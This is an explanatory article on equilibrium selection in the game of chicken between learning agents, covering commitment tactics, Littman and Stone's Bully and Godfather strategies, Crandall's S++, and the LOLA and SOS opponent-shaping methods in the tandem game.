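# Equilibrium selection in games of chicken between learning agents

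## The game of chicken and learners that take each other into account

The game of chicken models a conflict between two players who each want the other to give way, and who both lose most if neither does. The name comes from a dare in which two drivers head towards each other on a narrow road. A driver who swerves loses face, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves wins, and if both go straight they crash. Political scientists and economists apply the game to standoffs such as Cold War nuclear brinkmanship. Biologists call the game hawk–dove and apply it to animals competing for territory.

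Machine learning researchers have their own reason to study the game of chicken. A program that interacts repeatedly with another program can learn by changing its behaviour a little each time. Some programs also take into account that the other program is learning, and try to influence it. This works well against an opponent that only adapts, but two programs that both try to influence each other can end up in the crash, where neither yields. Much of the difficulty, though, is present in the game even without learning.

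### Payoffs and equilibria

The payoffs below come from *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2021), a study of learning agents that can predict each other's moves. The first number in each cell is player A's payoff, and the second is player B's.

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 30, 30 | 0, 40 |
| **A goes straight** | 40, 0 | −30, −30 |

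A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. If A goes straight and B swerves, A gets 40 and would get 30 by swerving, while B gets 0 and would get −30 by going straight. This is therefore an equilibrium, and so is the reverse, in which A swerves and B goes straight.

Mutual swerving fails the test because each player gets 30 but could get 40 by going straight while the other still swerves. The crash also fails, since either player could raise its payoff from −30 to 0 by swerving. The outcome with the highest total payoff (60) is therefore not an equilibrium. The two outcomes that pass the test each have a total payoff of 40, all of which goes to one player.

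There is a third equilibrium, in which both players randomise. Say B goes straight with probability q. Swerving then earns A 30(1 − q), because A gets 30 if B swerves and nothing if B doesn't. Going straight earns A 40(1 − q) − 30q, or 40 − 70q. A is willing to randomise only if the two are worth the same:

30 − 30q = 40 − 70q, so q = 1/4.

By symmetry, A must also go straight with probability 1/4. Both players then swerve 9 times in 16, exactly one swerves 6 times in 16, and they crash once in 16. Each player's expected payoff is 30 × 3/4 = 22.5.

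That is a little better than a fair coin toss between the two pure equilibria, in which neither player randomises. The coin toss never produces a crash or mutual swerving, and it gives each player an average of (40 + 0)/2 = 20.

The mix depends on how bad the crash is. If a crash loses each player 300 instead of 30, the same calculation gives q = 1/31. Each player then expects a payoff of about 29, because the other rarely goes straight. A worse crash therefore makes this equilibrium better for both players, provided that both play it.

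### Why the game does not pick an equilibrium

Of the three equilibria, A prefers the one in which B yields, and B prefers the one in which A yields. The table gives no reason to favour either. Swapping the players' names leaves it unchanged, so any argument that A should go straight works equally well for B. This is the equilibrium selection problem: a game has several equilibria, the players prefer different ones, and nothing in the game determines which they will play.

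The mixed equilibrium is the only one that gives both players the same expected payoff, but it always carries some risk of a crash and gives each player less than they would get if both swerved. A player who sees a chance of getting 40 also has little reason to settle for 22.5.

Schelling (1980, first published 1960) describes a version of the same standoff in *The Strategy of Conflict*. Two dynamite trucks meet on a road wide enough for one, so one of them has to back up. One driver backs up because he expects the other not to, and the other doesn't because he expects the first to, and so on without end. Schelling concluded that this reasoning never settles who backs up, and that one should look to the drivers' tactics to find the outcome.

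Players can also settle who yields by relying on something outside the payoff table, either a difference between them or a signal they both see. Among animals, the owner of a territory usually stands its ground and the intruder leaves. The opposite convention would be just as stable, and in one species of spider the occupant does leave when an invader turns up. A traffic light is an example of a shared signal, and game theorists study such arrangements as correlated equilibria.

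### Throwing away the steering wheel

The best-known tactic in chicken is to give up the ability to swerve. Suppose A pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window while B is watching. A can now only go straight. B gets 0 by swerving and −30 by going straight, so B swerves and A gets 40. Collins points out in *Strategic moves and commitment* that this is effectively a new game, played in two stages, and its equilibrium has A going straight and B swerving.

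*2 × 2 games played once*, a paper on laboratory experiments with such games, cites early work by Rapoport and Chammah (1966) for chicken as a model of strategic preemption, which here means committing before the other player does.

Schelling made the general argument that a bargainer can gain power over an opponent by restricting his own choices. In one example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants it for $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him, so he won't pay it. A seller who knows about the bet can only accept $16,000 or keep the house. In a driving example, Schelling suggested that right of way might go to the first driver to become fully and visibly insured, because that driver no longer has a reason to avoid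 an accident. The other driver has to yield and can't get the same insurance, since no company will insure him now.

In both examples, the commitment works only if the other side sees it in time. Schelling illustrated this with an imaginary culture in which oaths are absolutely binding. When people bargain face to face, whoever swears first wins. When they bargain by letter, an oath binds its author when he signs it, but the other party learns of it only when the letter arrives. If two such letters cross in the post, there is no sale, although both parties wanted one. Schelling also noted that a person who cannot receive messages may have the advantage, because news of the other's commitment can't deter him from making his own.

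In chicken, crossed letters mean two steering wheels lying on the road and −30 for each driver.

The table gives a rough estimate of how much the option to commit changes the odds. Suppose each driver decides, before the game and without seeing the other's choice, whether to throw the wheel away or keep it. If one throws and one keeps, the thrower gets 40 and the other gets 0. If both throw, both get −30. If both keep their wheels, assume they play the mixed equilibrium and expect 22.5 each. These four payoffs have the same ranking as in chicken, so the decision about the wheel is itself a game of chicken, and the selection problem remains, one stage earlier. In the symmetric equilibrium, each driver throws the wheel with probability 7/19, or about 37%. The overall chance of a crash rises from about 6% to about 16%, and each driver's expected payoff falls from 22.5 to about 14.2. A driver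 gains from the option if the other doesn't have it, but if both have it and can't settle who goes first, both are worse off than if neither did.

### The contrast with the prisoner's dilemma

Most research on cooperation between learning agents has used another game, the prisoner's dilemma, and its results do not carry over to chicken automatically. In the prisoner's dilemma each player either cooperates or defects. Hutter sets the payoffs so that the two games differ in a single cell: if both defect, each gets 10, where two players who go straight in chicken get −30. (Papers on chicken often write "cooperate" for swerving and "defect" for going straight, which makes the games look more alike than they are.)

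Because of that one cell, the best reply in chicken to an opponent who goes straight is to swerve. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns more than cooperating whether the opponent defects (10 rather than 0) or cooperates (40 rather than 30), so mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

The prisoner's dilemma has one equilibrium, which both players dislike, and the difficulty is getting away from it. In chicken, the players have to settle who gets the better outcome. Stubbornness helps there, because a visible commitment to defect is worth 40. The same commitment gains nothing in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, since the opponent was going to defect anyway.

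### What a naive learner does

A learner's strategy in chicken can be a single number, its probability of going straight. After each round, the learner works out whether a slightly higher or lower probability would have a better expected payoff, and moves a small step in that direction. The slope of the expected payoff is called the gradient, and the learning rate sets the size of the step. The learner is naive if it calculates the gradient as if the opponent's strategy were fixed, even though the opponent is also updating its strategy.

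The expected payoff from going straight minus that from swerving is 10 − 40q, where q is again the opponent's probability of going straight. The slope therefore changes sign at the mixed equilibrium, where q is a quarter. The learner's number goes up when q is below a quarter and down when q is above it.

Two naive learners start close together, A going straight with probability 0.20 and B with probability 0.24. The advantage of going straight is 10 − 40 × 0.24 = 0.4 for A and 10 − 40 × 0.20 = 2 for B. Both probabilities rise, but B's rises faster and passes 0.25 first. A then does better by swerving more, which makes going straight still more attractive to B, and the two move apart until A always swerves and B always goes straight. Because any small difference grows, the learners would reach the mixed equilibrium only if they started at exactly the same probability and took the same steps.

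Hutter found this pattern in learners with rather more to adjust, since each could also react to a prediction of the other's move. One of two naive learners came to yield every time and the other to go straight every time, for an average payoff of 20. Small differences in the starting parameters decided which was which. This is arbitrary and, for the loser, harsh. It is also safe in one respect: mutual straight-driving is not a stable outcome for naive learners, because each of them can always improve on −30 by swerving more. (In the prisoner's dilemma the same kind of learner simply ends up defecting.)

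### What it means to shape an opponent

A player can influence how a naive opponent learns, because the opponent's next learning step depends on what the player does now. Opponent shaping means choosing one's own behaviour to steer the opponent's learning in a preferred direction.

Suppose both players are at the mixed equilibrium, each going straight a quarter of the time. A naive learner has no reason to move from there. If A raises its probability of going straight to 0.30, its expected payoff doesn't change at first, because both actions earn 22.5 against an opponent who goes straight a quarter of the time. But going straight is now 2 points worse for B than swerving, so B's next step is towards swerving. If that step lowers B's probability of going straight to 0.20, A's expected payoff rises to 24.6 and B's falls to 20.6. A can repeat the push until B always yields. This is a slower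 version of throwing the wheel away that works through the opponent's learning, without an announcement.

Hutter distinguishes two things such a learner adds to the naive gradient, anticipation and shaping. With anticipation, the learner computes its best direction for where the opponent will be after the opponent's next step. With shaping, it also accounts for how its own move will change that step. The two best-known methods, both from 2018, are LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) and SOS (Stable Opponent Shaping). LOLA builds the opponent's next step into its own gradient. SOS does the same but weakens the shaping part where it would disrupt a stable point.

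Shaping first became known as a way to achieve cooperation. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* reports that LOLA was among the first methods to learn tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a player starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. But a shaping learner still maximises only its own payoff, so cooperation arises when the learner does best by drawing the opponent into it. The same article warns that shaping can also be used to extort. In chicken, a player gets the highest payoff, 40, when it holds firm and the other player surrenders.

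The Cooperative AI Foundation notes that LOLA and SOS implicitly treat the opponent as a naive learner, so when two shapers meet, each wrongly predicts how the other will respond. If both players in the example above move from 0.25 to 0.30 at once, each expecting the other to retreat, each player's expected payoff falls from 22.5 to 20.4. A naive learner would then swerve more, but a shaper may keep pushing if it still calculates that the other is about to give way.

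## Two stubborn leaders in repeated chicken

### Two firms that both want to lead

Economists knew of this clash from the theory of duopoly, a market with two sellers, long before anyone wrote learning programs. Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost, and the market price is 12 minus their total output. In the model of the French economist Cournot, the firms choose their outputs at the same time. In equilibrium, each firm produces 4 units, the price is 4 and each firm earns 16.

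In 1934 Heinrich von Stackelberg analysed what happens if one firm commits to its output first and the other adapts. Suppose the first firm, the leader, produces 6 units. The follower then earns (6 − q)q from producing q units, so it does best by producing 3. The price is then 3, so the leader earns 18 and the follower 9. But if both firms act as leaders and produce 6 units each, total output is 12, the price is zero and neither earns anything.

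| | Firm B leads | Firm B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A leads** | 0, 0 | 18, 9 |
| **Firm A waits** | 9, 18 | 16, 16 |

These payoffs are ranked as in chicken, with leading in place of going straight. Choosing whether to lead is therefore itself a game of chicken, like choosing whether to throw away the steering wheel. In the symmetric equilibrium, each firm leads with probability 2/11 and expects to earn about 14.7, less than the 16 each would earn if neither could lead.

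Dowrick (1986), in *von Stackelberg and Cournot Duopoly*, showed that both firms want to lead whenever each firm's best reply to a larger output from its rival is to produce less, as it is here. *Stackelberg*, a chapter in *Disequilibrium Economics*, calls the case of two leaders economic warfare, which the firm with better financial backing would presumably win.

According to *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1996), von Stackelberg thought that theory could not in general determine which firm would lead. Van Damme and Hurkens select a leader when the firms' costs differ by comparing the risk of the two equilibria. In its simplest form, their measure is what the leader would lose by waiting, multiplied by what the follower would lose by leading too. The equilibrium with the larger product is the safer one to expect. Suppose each unit costs firm A 1 to make and still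 costs firm B nothing. If both commit to their leader's outputs, A loses 2.50 while B earns 3.25, so the clash is more dangerous for A. The product is about 17.8 if B leads and 12.5 if A leads, so the method selects B, the cheaper producer, as leader. With equal costs both products are 18, and the method does not select a leader.

### Bully and Godfather

Littman and Stone (2001), in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, tested leaders of this kind against learning programs. Their interest came from the US government's auctions of radio spectrum, where bidders are not allowed to talk to each other but can threaten each other through their bids. The slides for a related talk by Stone and Littman, *Leading Best-Response Strategies in Repeated Games*, give an example in which bidder A is winning licence 37 for $1 million while A and B compete for licence 63. B bids $1.1 million for licence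 37 and, at the same time, $13,000,037 for licence 63. The last two digits of the second bid match the number of the licence on which B has just outbid A.

In their version of chicken, each player gets 3 if both swerve and 1 if they crash. If only one goes straight, that player gets 3.5 and the other gets 1.5. Crashing is only 0.5 worse than yielding, compared with 30 worse in Hutter's table. Going straight has a higher expected payoff than swerving as long as the opponent goes straight less than half the time.

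The learners use Q-learning, a standard method in which a program keeps an estimate of how much each action will earn from now on. After each round it updates the estimate for the action it took:

new estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × (payoff + 0.9 × best estimate for the next round)

The last 0.9 is a discount factor, which makes later payoffs count for less. The program normally takes the action with the highest estimate, but in a tenth of rounds it picks at random, in case the other action has become better. Littman and Stone used two versions, both naive learners. Q0 has no memory and keeps one estimate for swerving and one for going straight. Q1 stores its own previous action and keeps a separate pair of estimates for each possible previous action, so it can learn that going straight leads to a bad payoff one round later.

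The two leader strategies don't learn. Bully, the repeated-game version of von Stackelberg's leader, works out the opponent's best reply to each of its own actions, then picks the action that earns it the most after that reply and plays it in every round. In chicken, Bully gets 1.5 if it swerves, because the opponent's best reply is to go straight, and 3.5 if it goes straight, because the best reply is then to swerve. It therefore always goes straight.

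Godfather makes an offer backed by a threat. It first computes each player's security level, the payoff a player can guarantee whatever the other does. In this game, swerving guarantees 1.5. It then looks for a pair of actions that gives both players more than their security levels, and only mutual swerving does. Godfather swerves in the first round and after any round in which the opponent swerved. If the opponent went straight, Godfather goes straight in the next round, because that limits the opponent to at most 1.5.

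In chicken this amounts to tit-for-tat, but carrying out the threat is worse for the punisher than it is in the prisoner's dilemma. A Godfather that punishes an opponent who keeps going straight gets a payoff of 1, but it could get 1.5 by giving in.

### How the leaders did against learners

Each pairing ran for 30,000 rounds. Littman and Stone averaged the payoffs over the last 5,000 and repeated the whole run 100 times. The table gives the average payoff per round to the strategy on the left.

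| Strategy | Against Q0 | Against Q1 |
|---|---|---|
| Q0 | 2.452 | 2.391 |
| Q1 | 2.535 | 2.868 |
| Bully | 3.375 | 3.374 |
| Godfather | 2.849 | 2.948 |

Bully did best, and its results hardly varied between runs. It fell short of 3.5 only because the learners kept experimenting. A learner that picks at random in a tenth of rounds goes straight in 5% of all rounds, so Bully averages 0.95 × 3.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 3.375. The same calculation gives the learner about 1.475. Against Q1, Godfather reached mutual swerving with a similar small loss, and the learner earned about as much as Godfather did.

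When Q0 played against itself, the average was close to 2.5, the midpoint of 3.5 and 1.5, but individual runs varied widely. According to Littman and Stone, this happens because one learner ends up yielding to the other, as with Hutter's naive learners, and which one yields is random.

Q1's payoff of 2.87 against itself surprised them. It is close to the payoff for mutual swerving and varied very little, even though Q1 doesn't remember what the opponent did and so can't make threats. From a preliminary look, they concluded that the two learners swerve for a while, and then one tries going straight. This works until the opponent adapts, and the learner then returns to swerving. The cycle repeats every few dozen rounds. They saw the same pattern when Godfather played Q0, which doesn't remember the action it was punished for.

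In the prisoner's dilemma, Bully defects and earned only about 1.2 per round against Q1, while Godfather earned 2.95. *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Kearns, 2024) shows that in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a leader that commits in advance to a whole algorithm, including how it will respond to the other player's moves, can earn more than by repeating the best commitment for a single round. In chicken, such a leader can't earn more than a Bully whose opponent yields, because that Bully already gets the highest payoff in the table.

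### When two leaders meet

Littman and Stone argued from the rules how the leaders would play against each other, but did not run these matches. Two Bullies go straight in every round and get 1 each, less than either could guarantee itself by swerving. Each chooses its action on the assumption that its opponent will adapt, and cannot react when the opponent doesn't. Two Godfathers both swerve in the first round, and each keeps swerving because the other did, so both get 3 per round. Littman and Stone therefore suggest that Godfather may be the safer strategy in chicken, even though Bully earns more against learners.

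Godfather is safer only against some opponents. If a Godfather meets a Bully, it swerves once, then goes straight to punish Bully for going straight. Bully doesn't react, so they crash in every round from the second on. A mistake can also do lasting harm between two Godfathers. If one goes straight by accident, the other goes straight in the next round while the first swerves, and they then alternate for an average of 2.5 turns each. If the one due to swerve goes straight by mistake during this time, both punish and keep crashing until one swerves by mistake.

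Littman and Stone also remark that chicken gives players an incentive to act stupid, since seeming unable to learn works like throwing away the steering wheel. Two clever players will therefore each try to look as if they won't back down, which creates a second game of chicken over who holds off learning for longer. In their payoffs, compared with yielding, a player gets 0.5 less in each round that ends in a crash and 2 more in each round in which the opponent yields. A player that holds out through 100 crashes and then wins has made up its losses after 25 more rounds. Over 30,000 rounds, that makes holding out very attractive, but the opponent has the same incentive, and while both hold out, each gets 1 per round.

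Learning quickly is therefore a disadvantage in this game if the opponent learns slowly. A player can even benefit from seeming unable to understand threats, because a leader gains nothing by threatening such a player. Schelling's bargainer who cannot receive messages has the same advantage.

### Punishing a bully without crashing

A cautious player invites bullying. Designers of self-driving cars face this problem, because a car that always gives way to avoid a collision will lose its right of way to any aggressive driver. Littman returned to the subject with colleagues at Brown University in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee et al., 2019), which looks for a punishment that would deter a bully with the least loss to the punisher.

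Cooper and colleagues set a cap, θ, on the bully's payoff. The punisher picks the policy that earns it the most among those that keep the bully at or below θ, even if the bully replies as well as it can. They call this a Stackelberg punishment. It is the same as von Stackelberg's leadership when there is no cap, and it is the harshest punishment the game allows when the cap is the lowest the punisher can enforce.

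In two-action chicken this adds nothing, because the punisher can only punish by going straight, which is also what a bully does. The idea needs a game with more options, such as the online driving game used by Cooper and colleagues, in which two cars approach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. The car that starts closer has the right of way. A driver earns $0.13 for crossing, minus one cent for every two seconds it takes. In this game an uncapped leader always takes the bridge first, and the harshest punishment is to block the bridge forever. A leader with a cap of $0.02 drives onto the bridge, holds the other driver up for 18 seconds and then moves on.

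The virtual car followed the right-of-way rules by default and never forced a collision. If the human driver bullied it, it switched to the punishment for the next round, then returned to its default behavior once the driver behaved. It honked when bullied and throughout each punishment round. A control group met a car that always backed off.

About 15% of participants in each group never bullied the car. That left 31 people in the group that faced punishment and 16 in the control group, each playing 20 rounds. In the punishment group, 14 of the 31 stopped after bullying once. None of the 16 in the control group did, and the difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0016). The other 17 in the punishment group bullied again, though most stopped after a few rounds.

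The experiment can't separate the effect of the punishment from the effect of the horn. In informal trials, Cooper and colleagues found that people didn't understand why the car was behaving that way unless it honked. This fits the two-action case, in which nobody can tell from a single round whether a player who goes straight is a bully or is punishing one. The punishment worked on people who noticed their losses and adapted. If a driver had been committed to bullying whatever happened, both the driver and the car would have kept losing money.

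### Programs that try leading first

Littman and Stone concluded that a player facing an unknown opponent can't tell whether to lead or to follow, and suggested mixing the two. Crandall's *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games* (2014) developed that suggestion into a working method. His best-known program, S++, learns which to use from a set of ready-made strategies, called experts.

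Some of the experts are leaders. Each has a target outcome, such as mutual swerving or the opponent always yielding, and keeps a running total of how much the opponent has gained by departing from it. The expert punishes the opponent while the total is above zero, then returns to its part of the target outcome. The punishment therefore depends on the size of the gain, whereas Godfather responds only to the last move. Other experts are followers. One learns the best reply to the opponent's past behaviour, and others play their part in an outcome that the opponent may be demanding.

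S++ chooses among the experts using an aspiration level, which is its current estimate of the average payoff it can get. The level starts at the highest payoff that any expert could achieve, and S++ considers only experts that could reach it. After each trial the level moves towards the payoff that S++ received. In Crandall's version of chicken, the payoffs are 1 for going straight against a swerver, 0.84 each for mutual swerving, 0.33 for yielding and 0 for a crash. S++ therefore starts by trying to make the opponent yield, and considers a fair outcome only after its aspiration level has dropped below 0.84. With the 1% adjustment per round that Crandall used, this takes 18 rounds if they are all crashes.

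In *Learning in Repeated Games*, Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues (2014) found that two copies of S++ playing chicken first try to bully each other, then discover that this doesn't work and learn to swerve. This sometimes took more than 50 rounds, so S++ did rather poorly early in the game. The two leaders eventually stop crashing because both can lower their demands.

A later version of the program, called S#, can also send and respond to simple messages that propose a plan, make a threat or comment on the last round. *Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2017) tested S# with 66 people in chicken and two other games. Across the three games, messages doubled the share of rounds with mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. Two copies of S# cooperated more than two people did. Unlike many of the people, S# usually kept cooperating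 once cooperation had begun and carried out the plans it had announced.

Crandall and colleagues also ran S++ and 24 other algorithms against one another in 144 types of two-player game, for up to 50,000 rounds. In the longest games, Bully tied with S++ for first place on average payoff but came 20th on worst-case performance, where S++ was again first. Godfather came 22nd on average payoff and 23rd on worst-case performance. Average payoff depends on which algorithms are in the tournament, and Bully does better when many of its opponents give way.

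Bully and Godfather also depend on knowing the opponent's payoffs. In his 2014 paper, Crandall ran further tournaments in which each player's estimates of the other's payoffs contained random errors. Both strategies then earned clearly less, while S++ earned almost as much as before. Such an error could matter in chicken because a Bully that wrongly estimates that its opponent prefers yielding to crashing will keep crashing until the game ends.

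S++ bullies weaker learners in chicken, but Crandall and colleagues found that it learns to give way to a Bully. Giving way is its best available reply and earns it 0.33. Someone choosing a program to play against S++ would therefore get more in the long run from Bully (1) than from another copy of S++ (0.84). The choice between the two programs has exactly the same payoffs as the original game of chicken, and if the person on the other side reasons the same way, both choose Bully and get 0.

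## Two learners that each expect the other to give way: the tandem game

LOLA calculates each learning step on the assumption that its opponent is about to adapt. Two LOLA learners can therefore both end up as leaders, even though LOLA, unlike Bully, has no rule for holding firm. This is easiest to see in the tandem game, which can be solved with a few lines of algebra.

### The LOLA gradient

The parameters θ_A and θ_B are the numbers that define player A's and player B's strategies. V_A(θ_A, θ_B) is A's expected payoff when the players use these strategies, and V_B is B's. The symbol ∇_A means the slope with respect to A's parameters. A naive learner in A's place moves θ_A in the direction ∇_A V_A.

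LOLA assumes that B is about to take one naive step, which would bring B's parameters to

θ_B + η ∇_B V_B(θ_A, θ_B).

Here η is the opponent learning rate, the size of the step that A expects B to take. LOLA then moves θ_A in the direction that most increases

V_A(θ_A, θ_B + η ∇_B V_B(θ_A, θ_B)).

A's parameters appear twice in this expression because they affect A's payoff both directly and through B's predicted step. Applying the chain rule and dropping terms of order η² or smaller leaves the naive gradient and Hutter's two corrections, anticipation and shaping.

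| Term | Formula | What it accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | ∇_A V_A | A's best direction against B's current strategy |
| Anticipation | η ∇_B V_B · ∇_B∇_A V_A | B will have moved by the time A's step takes effect |
| Shaping | η ∇_B V_A · ∇_A∇_B V_B | A's own move changes the step that B will take |

OpenAI's *Learning to model other minds* (2017), the announcement of LOLA, explains the shaping term as a product of two factors: how much A's payoff depends on a change in B's strategy, and how much B's learning step depends on A's strategy. If both are large, A can gain by accepting a worse payoff now to steer B's next step in a direction that benefits A.

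Three versions of this gradient are in use. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017), which introduced LOLA, left out the anticipation term because its focus was shaping. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) kept both corrections. Hutter also keeps both, but differentiates the full expression instead of using the first-order approximation, which gives the version known as exact LOLA.

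### Cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the experiments that made LOLA known for tit-for-tat, Foerster and colleagues gave each player −1 per round if both cooperated and −2 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 0 and the cooperator got −3. A strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners mostly learned to defect and averaged −1.98 per round. Pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06 and played tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for the naive pairs.

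The shaping term explains the difference. B gains from cooperating only if A is then more likely to cooperate in return. A benefits when B cooperates more, so the shaping term pushes A towards rewarding cooperation, and B's next step then moves it towards cooperating.

LOLA also scored higher than a naive learner when they played each other (−1.28 against −1.54), and a player did better with LOLA than with naive learning whichever of the two its opponent used. Foerster and colleagues then tried a second-order LOLA, which assumes that its opponent is a LOLA learner. Against ordinary LOLA, it scored −1.17 and its opponent −1.14, both less than the −1.04 that two ordinary LOLA learners each scored. Foerster and colleagues took this as an encouraging sign that LOLA would not start an arms race of ever deeper opponent models, at least in this game.

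In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) replaced the five probabilities with a neural network and found that LOLA then often ended in unconditional defection instead of cooperation. Two networks with different weights but identical behaviour could move to very different strategies after a single LOLA update. Their method, POLA, penalises changes in behaviour instead of changes in parameters, and it learned to reciprocate more reliably. In the tandem game, different parameters cannot produce the same behaviour, because each player's only parameter is its move.

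### Two riders facing opposite ways

Letcher and colleagues constructed the tandem game to show how LOLA can go wrong. Two riders sit on a tandem facing opposite directions. A pedals with force x and B with force y, and a negative number means pedalling backwards. Written as payoffs, the game is

V_A = −(x + y)² + 2x

V_B = −(x + y)² + 2y.

The squared term penalises both riders equally if their forces don't cancel out. The other term rewards each rider for pedalling forwards. So each rider would like to pedal forwards while the other pedals backwards.

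The joint payoff depends only on the total s = x + y. It is 2s − 2s², which is highest at s = 1/2, where it equals 1/2. (Hutter rewrites it as a square plus a constant and prints the constant as 1/8, but expanding the square shows that it should be 1/2.)

For naive learners, both slopes are 2 − 2s. Both riders push harder while s is below 1 and ease off while it is above 1, so they settle at s = 1 with a joint payoff of 0. Every split of this total effort between x and y is an equilibrium. At x = 1 and y = 0, A gets 1 and B gets −1, and at x = 0 and y = 1 the payoffs are reversed. The tandem game therefore has an equilibrium selection problem like chicken's, with a line of equilibria along which one rider gains what the other loses. Since the naive slopes are always equal, the difference between x and y never changes during learning, and the starting position determines which rider gets the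 higher payoff.

For LOLA learners, the anticipation term is −4η(1 − s) and the shaping term is 4ηs. At s = 1 the naive and anticipation terms are both zero, but the shaping term is 4η, so two LOLA learners move away from that point. With η = 0.1, A calculates that if it pedals slightly harder, B will ease off by a fifth of that amount, and A's payoff will rise by 0.4 per unit of extra force. B makes the same calculation about A, so both pedal harder and neither eases off. Each rider's payoff then falls by 2 per unit of extra force.

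The naive term starts to pull them back once s is above 1, and they stop where it balances the shaping term. For exact LOLA, A's predicted payoff is

−(s + 2η(1 − s))² + 2x.

Its slope with respect to x is 2 − 2(1 − 2η)(s + 2η(1 − s)), which is zero when

s = (1 − 2η + 4η²) / (1 − 2η)².

At η = 0.1 this gives s = 1.3125 and a joint payoff of about −0.82. The first-order version stops at 4/3, where each rider's average payoff is −4/9, and Letcher and colleagues found the same average in 300 simulated runs. The loss grows quickly with η:

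| Opponent learning rate η | Total force s | Joint payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive learners) | 1 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 1.12 | −0.28 |
| 0.1 | 1.31 | −0.82 |
| 0.2 | 2.11 | −4.69 |
| 0.3 | 4.75 | −35.6 |

As η approaches 1/2, the total force grows without limit.

Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant". Each learner accelerates to make the other comply, expecting it to respond, and both end up worse off because they push hard in opposite directions. Even after two exact LOLA learners have settled at s = 1.3125, each still predicts at every step that the other is about to reduce its force by 0.0625. This never happens, but LOLA doesn't compare its predictions with what the opponent then did. It also has no equivalent of the falling aspiration levels that let two copies of S++ stop crashing.

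### How SOS limits the shaping term

Without the shaping term, the problem disappears. The remaining method uses only the naive and anticipation terms. Zhang and Lesser proposed it in 2010, and Letcher and colleagues call it LookAhead. If neither naive learner would move from a point, the anticipation term is also zero there, so LookAhead learners don't move either. But they mostly defect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

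SOS adds the shaping term back after multiplying it by a factor p between 0 and 1, which it recalculates at every step. Two rules limit p:

- **Direction.** If the shaping term points against the LookAhead step, SOS reduces p until shaping cancels at most a fixed fraction a of that step. If it points broadly the same way, this rule allows p = 1.
- **Distance.** Near a point where the naive slopes are all zero, shaping has to fade out. SOS takes the combined length of the naive slopes, and if this is below a threshold b, p can be no larger than its square.

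SOS uses whichever rule gives the smaller p. Suppose η = 0.1, the riders are at s = 1.1, and a and b are both 0.5, as in Letcher and colleagues' tandem experiment. Each rider's naive term is −0.2 and its anticipation term is 0.04, so the LookAhead step is −0.16. The shaping term is 0.44. LOLA adds all of it to the LookAhead step, which gives 0.28, so the riders push forwards even though s is already too high. Under the direction rule, shaping may cancel only half of the 0.16, which limits p to 0.08/0.44, or about 0.18. The distance rule limits p to 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. SOS therefore uses p = 0.08, which gives a slope of about −0.12, so both riders ease off.

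Letcher and colleagues proved three results about SOS for sufficiently small learning rates. SOS learners can settle only at points where all the naive slopes are zero. They converge to a stable point of this kind if they start close enough to it. They almost never settle at a strict saddle, where the slopes are zero but some small disturbances grow. The convergence proof doesn't cover games like the tandem game, whose stable points form a line, but in the simulations SOS reached the line every time, with an average payoff of 0. In the prisoner's dilemma, SOS learned tit-for-tat about as well as LOLA.

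These guarantees don't help much with chicken. The mixed equilibrium is a strict saddle, so SOS learners will almost never settle there. The two pure equilibria are at the edge of the range of probabilities, where the naive slopes are not zero, so the convergence theorem doesn't cover them. Even in games it covers, the theorem doesn't determine which of several stable points the learners will reach.

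Limiting the shaping term can also remove a useful threat, as Hutter shows with a small ultimatum game. A proposer splits $10 either fairly, $5 each, or unfairly, keeping $8. The responder can reject the unfair split, and then both get nothing. A naive responder always learns to accept, because $2 is better than nothing. With η = 1, a LOLA responder sometimes learns to accept less often, since this gives the proposer a reason to offer the fair split. An SOS responder can't do this because it has only one parameter, so the direction rule forces it to move the same way as LookAhead, towards accepting.

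### Choosing a learner for the tandem game

Letcher and colleagues compared pairs of identical learners. Hutter also let LOLA play against SOS, with all learning rates at 0.1, random starting points and 100 runs per pairing. Since a common p would require the players to coordinate, he had each SOS learner calculate its own p. Two SOS learners did better on average than two LOLA learners, but LOLA exploited SOS in mixed pairs.

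This follows from the formulas above. The SOS learner reduces its force whenever s is above 1, because it has to move in the same direction as LookAhead. The LOLA learner increases its force whenever s is below 1.3125. When the two play each other, s ends up between 1 and 1.3125, so the LOLA learner's force rises at every step while the SOS learner's falls. Nothing in this game stops the process, and the gap between their payoffs widens for as long as they keep learning. The LOLA learner would exploit a naive learner in the same way.

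Hutter treats this as a choice by two principals, the people or organisations who each choose a learning agent and receive its payoff. Both do better if both choose SOS than if both choose LOLA, but each does better with LOLA whichever algorithm the other chooses. The choice of algorithm is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, and Hutter expects competing principals to choose LOLA unless they coordinate.

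When principals choose between Bully and S++ for repeated chicken, the best response to Bully is a program that gives way. In the tandem game, however, LOLA pushes without limit, so giving way to it eventually becomes worse than the clash. A principal who faces LOLA therefore has a reason to choose LOLA too.

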